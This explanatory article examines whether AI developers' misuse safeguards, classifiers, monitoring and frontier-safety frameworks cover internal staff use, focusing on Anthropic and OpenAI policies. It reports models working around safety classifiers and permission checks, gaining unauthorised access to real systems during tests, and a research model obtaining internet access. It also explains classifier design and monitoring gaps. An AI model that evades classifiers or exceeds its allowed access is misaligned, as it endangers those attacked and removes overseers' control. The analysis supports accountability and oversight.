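# AI developers' public claims that release safeguards also cover their own staff

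## What release safeguards are and how staff use differs

Release safeguards are the protections that apply when customers use an AI model: trained refusals, misuse classifiers, usage policies, monitoring and security controls. Companies that build the most capable models put them in place before selling access. The best-known of these developers are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. Their employees also use the models to write code, run experiments and test the next model. Some developers have said, or let readers infer, that these safeguards also apply to staff. Judging such a claim requires some knowledge of how the safeguards work, because they are separate and a request can be subject to some but not others.

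Staff use is called internal deployment, which means making a model available for work inside the company that built it, before, alongside or instead of release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, uses a narrower definition that covers only systems available exclusively to the developer. The wider definition fits practice better. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was the main model in use inside Anthropic while customers were also using it. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company deployed it internally first, as it does with its other frontier models.

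### The layers around a released model

Claude makes a convenient example because Anthropic has described its layers in some detail. Other developers' arrangements need not match.

The innermost layer is the model's training. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how the company's safeguards staff work with the teams that fine-tune Claude so that the model learns to decline help with illegal activity, malicious code and fraud. Trained refusals are part of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so they are present wherever that version of the model is used. But users find jailbreaks, which are prompting techniques that get a model to disregard its restrictions, and Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) concedes that anyone able to fine-tune a model can probably remove its safeguards fairly easily.

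Misuse classifiers are separate models that read the main model's prompts and answers and block or flag dangerous ones. They cover a short list of subjects. The first ones Anthropic put on a product of this kind, Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, screened only for help with biological weapons. DeepLearning.AI's article *Behold Mythos!* reported that by the release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, they covered cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, the building of cutting-edge AI, and distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers.

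Later review, which is possible only if exchanges are logged, catches some of what the classifiers let through. A monitor that runs afterwards has more time and computing power for each exchange, so it judges better, but it cannot stop an answer that has already been sent. It can also look at many exchanges together. Anthropic summarizes individual interactions and then examines the summaries for a whole account, since a hacking campaign or a weapons project may consist of requests that each look harmless. For the same reason, the company is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, which rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) discusses from a security engineer's point of view.

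Usage policies are the rules on what people may do with a model, and developers write the published ones for customers. Developers enforce these policies through customers' accounts. Anthropic, for example, can warn a customer or, in severe cases, terminate access.

Security for the model weights protects all the other layers, because anyone who copies the weights can run the model without classifiers or monitoring. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic added more than 100 security controls. One limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The files are very large, so stealing them would take a long time and the thief would be easier to catch. Another requires employees who need access to the weights to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and their permission expires automatically. Anthropic's standard does not cover some kinds of insider.

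### How a misuse classifier works

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes the design that Anthropic adopted. Developers write a set of rules, called a constitution, that sorts uses into prohibited ones, permissible ones that come close to the dangerous subject, and plainly harmless ones. They use the rules to generate artificial prompts and answers of each kind, then train a classifier on them. In the first version, one classifier checked the prompt and another checked the answer as it streamed out. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the safeguard cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but used 23.7% more computing and raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points.

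When separate classifiers check the prompt and the answer, the one that sees only the answer can miss harmful content written in code words. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced this problem with a single classifier that checks the prompt and then keeps checking the answer, a batch of tokens (word fragments) at a time, in the context of the whole conversation. This increased the safeguard's computation by about 50%, so they added a lighter classifier that screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger one. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because it doesn't refuse anything itself. In one version, about a tenth of the traffic went on to the stronger classifier.

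In the final version the screen is a linear probe, a small formula applied to the activations, the intermediate numbers that the model computes anyway while it writes. At each token *t* the probe estimates the probability that the exchange is harmful:

p = σ(W·ψₜ + b)

Here ψₜ is the activations at that point, W and b are values learned from labelled exchanges, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. During training the researchers averaged the score over a run of neighbouring tokens before applying σ, so that one stray word could not get a whole exchange flagged. The finished system adds roughly 1% more computation, and it refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. Testers made 198,000 attempts to break it over 1,700 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak (a strategy that works on most questions in a dangerous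 subject).

These numbers are good, but they describe only traffic that reaches the classifier. They don't measure coverage, the share of use on which a safeguard runs. Engineers have to connect the classifier to each route by which requests arrive, and they can disconnect it.

### One request from a customer

Suppose a customer opens the Claude app, picks Fable 5 and asks how to make a virus spread more easily. The usage policy forbids the question. The prompt goes to a server, where a classifier screens it. If the prompt passes, the model may still decline because of its training. If it starts to answer, the classifier checks the text as the model generates it.

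A conversation can continue after a request is flagged. ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class AI model* explains that high-risk requests fall back to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model. This affects Fable 5's test scores. In the system card, the technical report published with the model, Anthropic put Fable 5 roughly level with Mythos 5, its less restricted counterpart, on subjects where the classifiers do not trigger, and roughly level with Opus 4.8 where they do. Afterwards, Anthropic may keep the exchange in its logs for a time, a monitor may pick it out, and Anthropic may warn the customer or close the account. The customer does not handle the model's weights at any stage.

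Safeguards can differ between customers. Anthropic exempts vetted organisations from certain classifier actions but continues to monitor them. It also sells the same weights under two names. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September models describes Claude Fable 5.1 as the version for general use and Claude Mythos 5.1 as the same model with looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, for vetted users. A claim about "the model" therefore does not specify which safeguards apply. Anthropic's wording also varies, with the summary giving Mythos 5.1 "more permissive safeguards" and the section on evaluations describing it as having none.

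### The same request from an employee

An employee who asks the same question in the ordinary app, on an ordinary account, may encounter all of these layers, but staff often work elsewhere. In April 2025, Stix and colleagues called their account of the differences speculative because companies had published so little about internal use. Later disclosures have filled in parts of that account.

The simplest difference is the interface: staff reach models through coding agents, test scripts and data-collection platforms, and requests that bypass the product can also bypass its checks. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) that a software flag meant only for internal use switched off both the blocking and the logging of dangerous biology requests on the platforms where contractors rated and tested Anthropic's models.

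The employee may also be using a model that no customer has. Developers save snapshots of a model during training, and Stix and colleagues point out that a company can use a system internally at any stage, including before it adds the safeguards. OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it. Some models are never released. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes "Model 2", which Anthropic rates as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and keeps for internal use only. According to The Next Web, Model 2 had not gone through all the tests Anthropic runs before a release.

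In testing and research, staff may work with a helpful-only model, which is trained to follow instructions without the usual refusals. An employee who asks such a model the virus question needs no jailbreak, and if no classifier is running either, the employee will get an answer. Companies differ in who may use these models and under what rules.

Direct access to the weights removes the most safeguards. An employee who can load the model onto a research machine decides whether safeguards such as classifiers run alongside it. Anthropic requires a second person to approve access to the weights, but this approval does not replace a classifier that screens what the employee types afterwards.

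### Misuse by people and bad behaviour by models

The layers described so far are meant to stop people from using a model to do harm. Developers also guard against the model acting badly by itself, for instance by breaking out of a test environment or sabotaging the code it has been asked to write. Misuse involves a user with a harmful purpose, but a model can misbehave even when the user has asked for something ordinary. Anthropic's August 2026 definition of misalignment, which thezvi quotes, applies regardless of the user's intentions. It covers computations inside the model that could influence the output and that a reasonable person with full understanding would find unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable.

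The two dangers get different safeguards. Anthropic's February 2026 summary table lists internal monitoring, security controls and audits of the model's goals to guard against sabotage by a model. It lists real-time classifiers, repair of jailbreaks, vetting of exempt users and protection of the weights to guard against people seeking known chemical or biological weapons. If a company says only that it "monitors internal use", readers cannot tell which danger the monitoring addresses.

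That matters for staff because much of what Anthropic has disclosed about monitoring internal use concerns the model's conduct. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that detects a model trying to escape a test environment, blocks the action and alerts a human. The company also extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents, meaning models that carry out tasks on their own, and began building controls to keep employees from "accidentally running agents with weaker mitigations". Before the September release, monitoring of this sort caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers and broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the completions monitored. None of this establishes that an employee's question about a virus would be blocked, or that anyone would notice it. The same logs could also be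 used to detect misuse by staff, but only if someone searches them for it.

Safeguards of one kind also do not make up for the absence of the other. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The testers had turned off the cyber misuse safeguards to measure what the models could do. The isolation of the test environment failed and, in Anthropic's judgement, so did the models' alignment.

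### Why some staff need fewer restrictions, and why outsiders care about the rest

Some work is impossible with every safeguard on. A tester measuring how much a model could help a weapons maker learns little from a refusal. That is why Anthropic gives cyber evaluators models with reduced safeguards and ran its test of political influence campaigns on a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1. Red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, need an unguarded model for comparison. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, counted a jailbreak's answer as harmful only if it scored at least half as well as the answer from a model without safeguards. Training a classifier also takes examples of the exchanges it should block, which are hard to get from a model that refuses to write them.

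These reasons apply to particular jobs, which most people at an AI company do not hold. What the other employees can do with a model matters to outsiders because a weapon made with its help does its damage outside the company, whoever typed the prompt. Stix and colleagues exclude misuse by insiders from their report's scope, but they name the "rogue employee" with privileged access as a threat, and their argument about incentives applies to it. A developer that ships an unsafe product loses customers and reputation. The same lapse inside the company does it less harm, and safeguards often make a model less capable, so the company is under pressure to loosen them for the people whose productivity it cares about most. Those people also tend to get the strongest models first, when the public may not know that the models exist.

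## Six questions to put to a company's claim

A company's statement that "our safeguards apply to employees too" can be true and still mislead readers about what happens inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI developers, calls this kind of mistake an abstraction error, in which someone examines one part of a company correctly and treats the result as a finding about the whole. For example, an auditor might establish that the flagship product is well controlled and miss a riskier internal tool. Readers of a public statement have far less information than an auditor. They should first ask which safeguard, which model version, which people and which traffic the claim covers, then how binding it is and who outside the company can check it.

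### Which safeguard?

A clear answer names one mechanism and what it does, for example "a classifier screens prompts and answers for help with biological weapons and blocks what it finds". Words such as "safeguards", "protections" or "guardrails" are vague because they can cover very different things. In Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the AI Safety Level 3 protections include classifiers, exemptions from them for trusted users, red-teaming, rewards for reporting jailbreaks, and security controls. A company could apply that whole package to its staff and still exempt most of them from the classifiers, because the package includes exemptions.

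The verb matters as well, since a company that only "monitors" or "logs" requests does not block them.

A safeguard's behaviour can also change while its name stays the same. After Fable 5's launch, Anthropic retrained the model's biology classifier to trigger on many fewer harmless requests, and checked that it still generally triggered on harmful ones. A claim that staff have "the same biology classifier" as customers should therefore include the date to which it applies.

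### Which model version?

Which models does the claim cover? The best answer is a list that includes models without public names, though a rule such as "every model that any employee can use for ordinary work" is also good. "Our models", "released models" and "deployed models" are weaker answers because they may leave some internal models out. Besides training snapshots, developers keep differently fine-tuned variants, research models and previews for partners, as Brundage and colleagues point out. Some internal tools also have broader permissions than the public product.

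A promise about released models would not cover Anthropic's Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as writing, "We do not currently have plans to release this model externally."

"Deployed" is easier to miss, because most readers take it to mean "in use". California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the largest AI models, defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A company using the word in that sense could truthfully say it protects every model it deploys, even if it has no safeguards on models that only its staff use.

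A model's absence from a risk report proves little. Anthropic's risk reports must cover all its public models, but an internal model only if the company determines that it could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than models in an earlier report. Greater ability to help with weapons does not by itself trigger the requirement.

### Which people?

Contractors, vendors' staff and outside testers may also have access to a model inside a company, and a claim about "employees" does not necessarily cover them. The Next Web reported that roughly 50,000 people had access on Anthropic's human feedback platforms alone.

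A clear answer lists the groups the safeguard covers and, for each exemption, who holds it, for what work, who approved it and when it ends. Anthropic gave some of this information when it described a model in a security test as "intentionally running without cyber safeguards for evaluation purposes", which identifies the safeguard and the reason but not the people. Phrases such as "authorised users" and "where appropriate" identify none of these.

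A company can also state clearly whom a safeguard would cover without promising to adopt it. Anthropic's framework contains a passage on restricting what insiders, "up to and including the company's CEO", can do with very capable AI. But the passage belongs to a set of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

### Which interfaces and traffic?

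A company should list the routes by which staff reach its models, such as the chat app, coding agents, test scripts and research machines, then give the share of requests that the safeguard covers and describe the rest. OpenAI has come fairly close to this for one kind of monitoring. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that less than 0.1% of traffic falls outside OpenAI's monitoring of internal coding agents, and that most of this traffic is in bespoke or local setups.

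The description of the gap is more useful than the percentage. An employee who wanted to avoid the monitor would probably choose a local setup, so a tiny share of traffic could account for much of the risk. The percentage also concerns bad behaviour by the agents, not misuse by staff.

An answer is vague if it gives a percentage without a denominator or uses "internal traffic" without a definition. Even a good answer goes out of date, because a company can relax a filter's threshold, swap one classifier for another or route some users differently without changing the model. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift.

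### A worked example of coverage

The numbers in this example are invented. A company's staff send its models 10 million requests a month, and 7 million of them pass through misuse classifiers, so coverage is:

7,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 70%

Of the 10 million requests, 1,000 are about dangerous biology. Testers with an exemption sent 950 of these, and no classifier screened them. Other staff sent the remaining 50, which did pass through classifiers. Coverage of the requests that matter is therefore:

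50 ÷ 1,000 = 5%

Both figures are consistent with the claim "our safeguards apply to employees too". A reader also can't work out the second figure from the first, because dangerous biology makes up only 0.01% of the requests. If the company turned the classifiers on for all 950 exempt requests, overall coverage would rise only from 70% to 70.0095%.

The 5% may be justified if the company vetted the testers, limited the exemption to their project, logged their activity and reviewed the logs. The proportions are also realistic. When Anthropic searched its contractor platforms for dangerous biology, all but 62 of the 1,197 transcripts it flagged as high-risk came from its own teams or from red-teaming. But logging was also off in that case, so one of the conditions that would justify a low figure was missing.

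The 50 requests from staff without an exemption deserve more attention than the testers' 950. In the example, classifiers screened all 50, so coverage for this group is 100%. If 40 of them had instead gone through a test script that bypasses the classifiers, the group's coverage would fall to 20%, but coverage of all dangerous biology requests would fall only from 5% to 1%, which looks minor. A company that wants outsiders to judge its safeguards should publish coverage for staff without an exemption separately.

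A company may know that its classifiers screen exactly 70% of its traffic but have no idea how many dangerous requests were in the other 30%. To count them, it would have to search traffic that no classifier screened, and it may not have kept that traffic.

### How binding is the statement, and from what date?

The same claim deserves different weight depending on where it appears. This ranking lists the forms a claim can take, from hardest to easiest for a company to abandon.

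| Form of statement | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|
| Legal filing | The company told a public authority this and may face a penalty if it is false |
| Commitment in a safety framework | The company has promised to do this for as long as that version of the framework stands |
| Description in a system card or risk report | The company believed this was its practice on the date the document covers |
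| Stated plan | The company intended to do this and had probably not finished |
| Survey answer | The company gave this reply to that question at that time |
| Executive's remark | The speaker believed this, or wanted listeners to believe it |

The strongest form is not always the most informative, because outsiders may be unable to read it. California requires large developers to regularly send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, but exempts these summaries from its public records law. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments to the bill added this confidentiality and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

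The law also gives some force to weaker forms of claim. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as reproduced by Public.Law, requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes and bars any frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about how it manages catastrophic risk. The ban isn't limited to filings, so it could cover a survey answer or an interview. But it exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. An executive who wrongly said the classifiers covered everybody, but had sound reasons to think so, would probably be exempt.

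Readers should also check which document a promise appears in. Anthropic's Transparency Hub, a web page about its voluntary commitments, lists both the *Responsible Scaling Policy* and a Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic describes the policy as voluntary and addresses laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents, so the law does not automatically require the company to keep a promise made in the policy.

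The strength of a promise within a framework depends on its wording. Anthropic commits to protections that "will maintain or improve on" its AI Safety Level 3 protections. It
 calls its goals for future safeguards "not hard commitments", although it promises to grade its progress on them publicly.

Another question is which version of the policy the claim comes from. Five versions of Anthropic's policy took effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026. The company keeps earlier versions online with marked-up comparisons, so readers can see when a sentence was added or removed. thezvi takes such documents seriously but no longer literally, and expects that if a model crosses a threshold in a seemingly harmless way, the company will change the threshold or find a way around it. On that view, a commitment is good evidence of what a company intends but weaker evidence of what it will do when the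 commitment becomes hard to keep.

Descriptions of current practice need a date even more than promises do. Anthropic's August 2026 report describes the company's position as of 15 July. Anthropic promises either to follow the practices a risk report describes or to disclose noteworthy deviations, generally in a later report. The reports come three to six months apart, so readers could rely on a lapsed safeguard for much of that time. A company can also be wrong about its own practice, as Anthropic was in February 2026, when it published its first report without considering the contractor platforms as a source of risk.

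A company's plan is useful mainly as evidence of what the company has not yet fully done. Anthropic, for example, intends to collect logs of all critical AI development work and have AI search them for concerning behaviour by human insiders, among other things. A reader can infer that this search was not yet comprehensive when Anthropic wrote the plan.

Survey answers rank below plans because nobody has to revisit them, but they can reveal more about what a company does now. The question is fixed, which makes an evasive reply easier to spot. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, for instance, includes a question that lists seven ways of acquiring training data and a one-sentence answer that names the ones Anthropic uses. An executive's remark usually comes without a fixed question, a model version or a list of exemptions, so it is most useful as a reason to look for a written statement.

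### Who outside can check it?

A clear answer includes the reviewer's name, what the reviewer saw and when, and whether the company could stop publication. "Independent experts have reviewed our approach" gives none of these details.

The subject of a review matters as much as its independence. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and their risks, examined the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR had seen non-public material and disagreed in public, which is what one hopes for from an outside check. But the section it reviewed was not about misuse by staff, so the review is not evidence for or against a claim about classifiers on employees' requests.

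Reviewers with wide access may still work under conditions that favour the company. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and information about how they monitored internal use. The companies could not veto the public report, but they could redact their own non-public information. They could also withdraw without any announcement before they approved the use of that information. METR acknowledges that its need for good working relationships affected its decisions, including how hard it pushed back on redactions.

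Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit, which help in judging how much a review can support. At the lowest level, auditors spend a few weeks or months on one system and accept most of the company's statements at face value, so they can say little about internal deployment in general. At the second level, they work for months, interview staff across the company and check that the models they examined are the ones in use. A claim about all employees needs at least a second-level audit, and even then the auditors could miss problems in systems they did not sample. Only the highest level is meant to catch a hidden system with its safeguards removed, and Brundage and colleagues judged that level infeasible in January 2026.

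Outsiders can put specific questions to the company in writing. After Anthropic replied to a letter about its security-test incidents, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, sent a follow-up listing what the reply had left out. Of two points, the office wrote, "Your response is silent on both." If a company does not say whether its classifiers cover contractors, they may well do so, but until it answers, readers should not assume that its statement about "employees" includes contractors.

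## Whether safety frameworks count staff use as deployment

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities call for which safeguards. Many of the duties in these frameworks begin when the developer deploys a model. If deployment includes use by employees, the safeguards have to be ready before staff start working with the model. Otherwise, the safeguards can wait until release, and a model that the company never releases may never need them.

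Anthropic and OpenAI both use "deployment" to cover staff use as well as release. But the duties they attach to staff use are narrower than those for release, and mostly concern what a model might do by itself. Neither version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework nor version 2 of OpenAI's plainly commits the company to screening employees' requests for misuse. Until February 2026, Anthropic's framework did require some protection against misuse by employees.

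### Anthropic's policy before version 3

In version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, effective 14 May 2025, Anthropic defined Deployment Standards as measures to ensure safe use of its models by customers and by "internal users (i.e., our employees)". The standards were meant partly to reduce the risk of catastrophic misuse, so they covered an employee who wanted a model's help with a weapon.

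However, employees did not necessarily get the same safeguards as customers. The baseline standard, AI Safety Level 2, applied to every model and consisted of an enforced usage policy, training to refuse harmful requests, and automated detection of misuse. The standard also allowed Anthropic to disable the protections in its fine-tuning products for a few very low-risk uses involving "company personnel".

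The stricter AI Safety Level 3 applied once Anthropic could no longer rule out that a model would significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic then had to show that its safeguards could withstand persistent attempts at misuse. But the red-teaming requirement covered only "generally accessible systems", which would exclude a tool reserved for staff. In its October 2024 changelog entry for version 2.0, Anthropic said that internal use would "instead require a combination of access controls and monitoring". It applied the same rule to safety testing and to sufficiently trusted users.

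Version 2.2 allowed Anthropic to give trusted users a model with reduced safeguards if it could show that other controls gave equivalent assurance. Examples of these controls were vetting, secure access, monitoring, retained logs and procedures for responding to incidents. Anthropic could therefore have switched off the misuse classifiers for staff and still complied, as long as it controlled who had access and monitored their use.

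Alongside version 2.0, Anthropic published a non-binding plan that set out standard safeguards for general access through the app and the API, with adjustments for vetted partners and for work such as safety testing. Anthropic did not explain where ordinary use by employees fitted in.

Anthropic could continue training a model at the stricter level once it met the security standard, even if it did not yet meet the deployment standard. It needed safeguards against misuse when people began to use the model and, because the definition of deployment included use by employees, that applied to its own staff.

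Anthropic promised to publish summaries of its capability and safeguards reports when it deployed a model, but a footnote limited this promise to public deployment. If it went ahead only with training or "limited deployments", it expected to share evaluation details with a US government body instead. A model could therefore count as deployed for the purpose of safeguards without Anthropic having to publish these summaries.

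### What version 3.0 removed

Anthropic rewrote the policy in version 3.0, effective 24 February 2026, and dropped the definition of Deployment Standards along with the words about internal users. Version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026, does not restore them, and the changelog entries for the versions in between do not mention restoring them. Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December 2026.

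When Anthropic explained the rewrite, it did not mention that the policy had stopped naming employees. It gave three reasons for restructuring the policy, none of which is a reason for this change: tests of dangerous capabilities had proved too ambiguous to make a strong public case, the political climate was hostile to regulation, and some of the strictest safeguards were very hard for one company to achieve alone.

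*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, defends the rewrite on balance. It argues that a company does better to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow, though it worries that competitors will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. That defence makes sense for security against the best-resourced governments, but it is less convincing for staff use, because a company can restrict its own employees without waiting for anyone else.

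Most of the new policy is a table that lists, for each capability threshold, Anthropic's own plans and its recommendations for the whole industry. For models that can help people who have basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve on its AI Safety Level 3 protections, but it does not specify whose use those protections cover.

This promise arguably still includes employees, because Anthropic developed the protections under a policy that covered employees and now promises measures at least as robust, so leaving them out would be a step backwards. However, version 3.0 identifies the protections with a list of measures and a link to the May 2025 announcement, and does not refer to the old definition. Even if the promise does include employees, it would not give them the same classifiers as customers, since the old standard required only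 access controls and monitoring for internal use. The old wording is evidence of what Anthropic once required, but the company would have to confirm whether it still requires it.

The industry recommendations don't cover staff use either. In the rows on chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic asks developers to show that people will not become much more able to cause catastrophe through "usage of product surfaces" or theft of model weights, and an employee who asks an internal tool a question is doing neither.

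Anthropic mentions malicious employees only in the row on automated research, where it recommends that a developer show that even insiders with the greatest possible access would get no significant help in causing catastrophic harm. The developer would have to account for "internal tools that are less restricted than product surfaces", and Anthropic expects this to require an internal usage policy and controls on employees and contractors.

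The threshold for this recommendation is very high, and a model could be very useful to someone making a weapon long before meeting it. Under version 3.4, Anthropic will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress dramatically accelerates for reasons that probably relate to automation. The second test requires progress at double the earlier rate. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. At double the rate, one year would bring two years' worth of gains, or 9 × 9 = 81.

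Anthropic has promised to act on its industry recommendations in one situation: when it has, or is about to have, a model past the automated research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will. It will then require the kind of strong safety argument it recommends, and will delay development and deployment if necessary, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It separately promises to match its competitors' overall risk reduction if all those with such models can make strong safety arguments. Neither promise applies in a close race where even one competitor cannot make that argument, which is also when the pressure to give staff the strongest model quickly would be greatest.

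### What internal deployment triggers at Anthropic now

Version 3 still refers to "internally deployed models", so in that sense Anthropic counts staff use as deployment. The resulting duties are mainly to report.

In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic promised that its risk reports would cover any internal model it determined could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. A footnote tied these risks to the thresholds in the policy's main table, which include chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4 counts only risks from misalignment and automated research. The changelog lists a refined approach to reporting on individual models and a new rule on coverage dates, but not this narrowing. Someone who read version 3.0 in February and then only the changelog would probably have missed it.

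The rules for reports between the regular ones also differ for public and internal models. Anthropic must publish a risk analysis if it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has analysed in public, and the relevant risks include weapons. An internal model triggers this duty only if it poses greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Anthropic must then publish within 30 days of determining that the model poses those risks, though staff may already have been using it for some time before that determination.

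A later risk report must also explain how Anthropic decided to deploy such a model internally and whether the decision still looks reasonable. Outsiders can use the report to assess the decision, but only after staff have begun using the model. GovAI considers the reports valuable for transparency but notes that they still rely largely on what the company chooses to disclose.

Anthropic does have an earlier check, a "pre-internal-deployment review process", which its August 2026 risk report covers in a section of the chapter on misalignment in high-stakes settings. A company can truthfully cite such a review when asked whether it assesses models before staff use them, but that would not establish that anyone had considered misuse by those staff.

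Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a further restriction outside the framework in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wrote that the company would, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, which aims to make models more powerful. The wait does limit internal use, but it restricts only one kind of work for two weeks and does not screen anyone's requests. Anthropic had not updated the policy to include it by 2 December.

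### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 15 April 2025) lists examples of the deployments it covers but gives no single definition of deployment. It covers, for example, every frontier model that OpenAI plans to deploy externally and any agentic system that substantially advances the frontier of capability, "including significant agents deployed only internally". Staff use of such an agent therefore counts as deployment. The examples do not mention internal models that only answer questions. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders who oversee the framework, decides unclear cases.

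OpenAI's safety framework sets two capability levels for the models it covers. A High model significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A Critical model creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat. OpenAI generally requires sufficient safeguards before deployment for a High model, and during development as well for a Critical model.

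Read alone, the general rule suggests that a High model needs the full set of safeguards before staff can use it. OpenAI's more detailed requirements are different for each of the three subjects it tracks:

- **Biology and chemistry.** A model is High if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI requires security controls, and requires safeguards against misuse "before external deployment".
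- **Cybersecurity.** A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. OpenAI requires security controls, safeguards against misuse "for external deployment", and safeguards against a misaligned model "for large-scale internal deployment".
- **AI self-improvement.** A model is High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a highly capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI requires only security controls.

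Cybersecurity is thus the only subject in which staff use brings its own safeguards at the High level, and those guard against the model rather than employees. OpenAI explains, reasonably, that a model with strong hacking skills that can also work autonomously for long periods might get around the company's sandboxes and monitoring. OpenAI could then lose its ability to track all the other risks. OpenAI also doesn't define "large-scale", so a reader cannot tell whether a trial with a few hundred engineers would qualify.

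Some safeguards against a misaligned model could also catch a malicious employee. OpenAI's examples include recording every agent action in a database that nobody can edit, and requiring human approval for some actions. An employee who directed an agent to attack a company would leave a record in that database. Human approval would help less if the same employee were approving the actions.

Even if OpenAI applied its misuse standard to staff, it would not necessarily need a classifier. The framework lets it argue instead that users cannot get dangerous help from the model, that monitoring would stop them in time, or that the people with access are trustworthy. OpenAI calls the last argument "trust-based access", and a company could easily make that argument about employees it has already vetted. Whether the argument is sufficient depends on how many people have access and how well the company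 knows them.

OpenAI addressed malicious staff at the Critical level, writing that its approach would need to be robust to "malicious actors (either internal or external)" as well as to misaligned models. It also committed to halting further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. As of April 2025, no OpenAI model had reached that level, and the company expected to update the framework before one did.

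### What OpenAI changed in 2026

In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that its Astra model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, as it had earlier warned might happen. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at this level. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

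Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI could no longer wait until release to put Astra's safeguards in place, and those safeguards had to account for malicious insiders. OpenAI's announcement describes the safeguards required for critical capabilities under two headings, robustness against cyber abuse and "Alignment & monitoring". A claim that these safeguards also cover staff could be true of one group but not the other.

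OpenAI then addressed an even earlier stage, training, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026. It argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Ideally this would be a safety case, a comprehensive argument from evidence of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

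The post came during a pause in training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models, which lasted from 20 September to 1 October. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, OpenAI explained that a research model had gained limited internet access. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before it moves from staff use to release.

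This makes staff use a stage with its own entry check, which is clearer than the 2025 list of examples. The document's headings also indicate what OpenAI emphasises at each stage. During research, it contains models in sandboxes. For internal deployment, the heading is "test alignment, closely monitor behavior". Misuse appears in the heading for external deployment, where OpenAI aims to "protect against misuse and misalignment at scale". OpenAI may still screen staff requests, since a heading cannot list every safeguard. But OpenAI made the same division for High models in 2025, and a review before staff use could test the model thoroughly while assuming that staff will not misuse it.

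### The same internal model under each framework

Suppose a developer builds an agent that can help a novice make a known biological weapon. It gives the agent to 3,000 employees and has no plan to release it.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy would have required the developer to have access controls and monitoring for those employees. Version 3.0 would have required it to cover the agent in a risk report if it judged the weapons risk significantly greater than that of its public models. Under version 3.4, that risk would no longer be enough to require this. The policy does not make clear whether its promise to maintain the AI Safety Level 3 protections applies to the agent.

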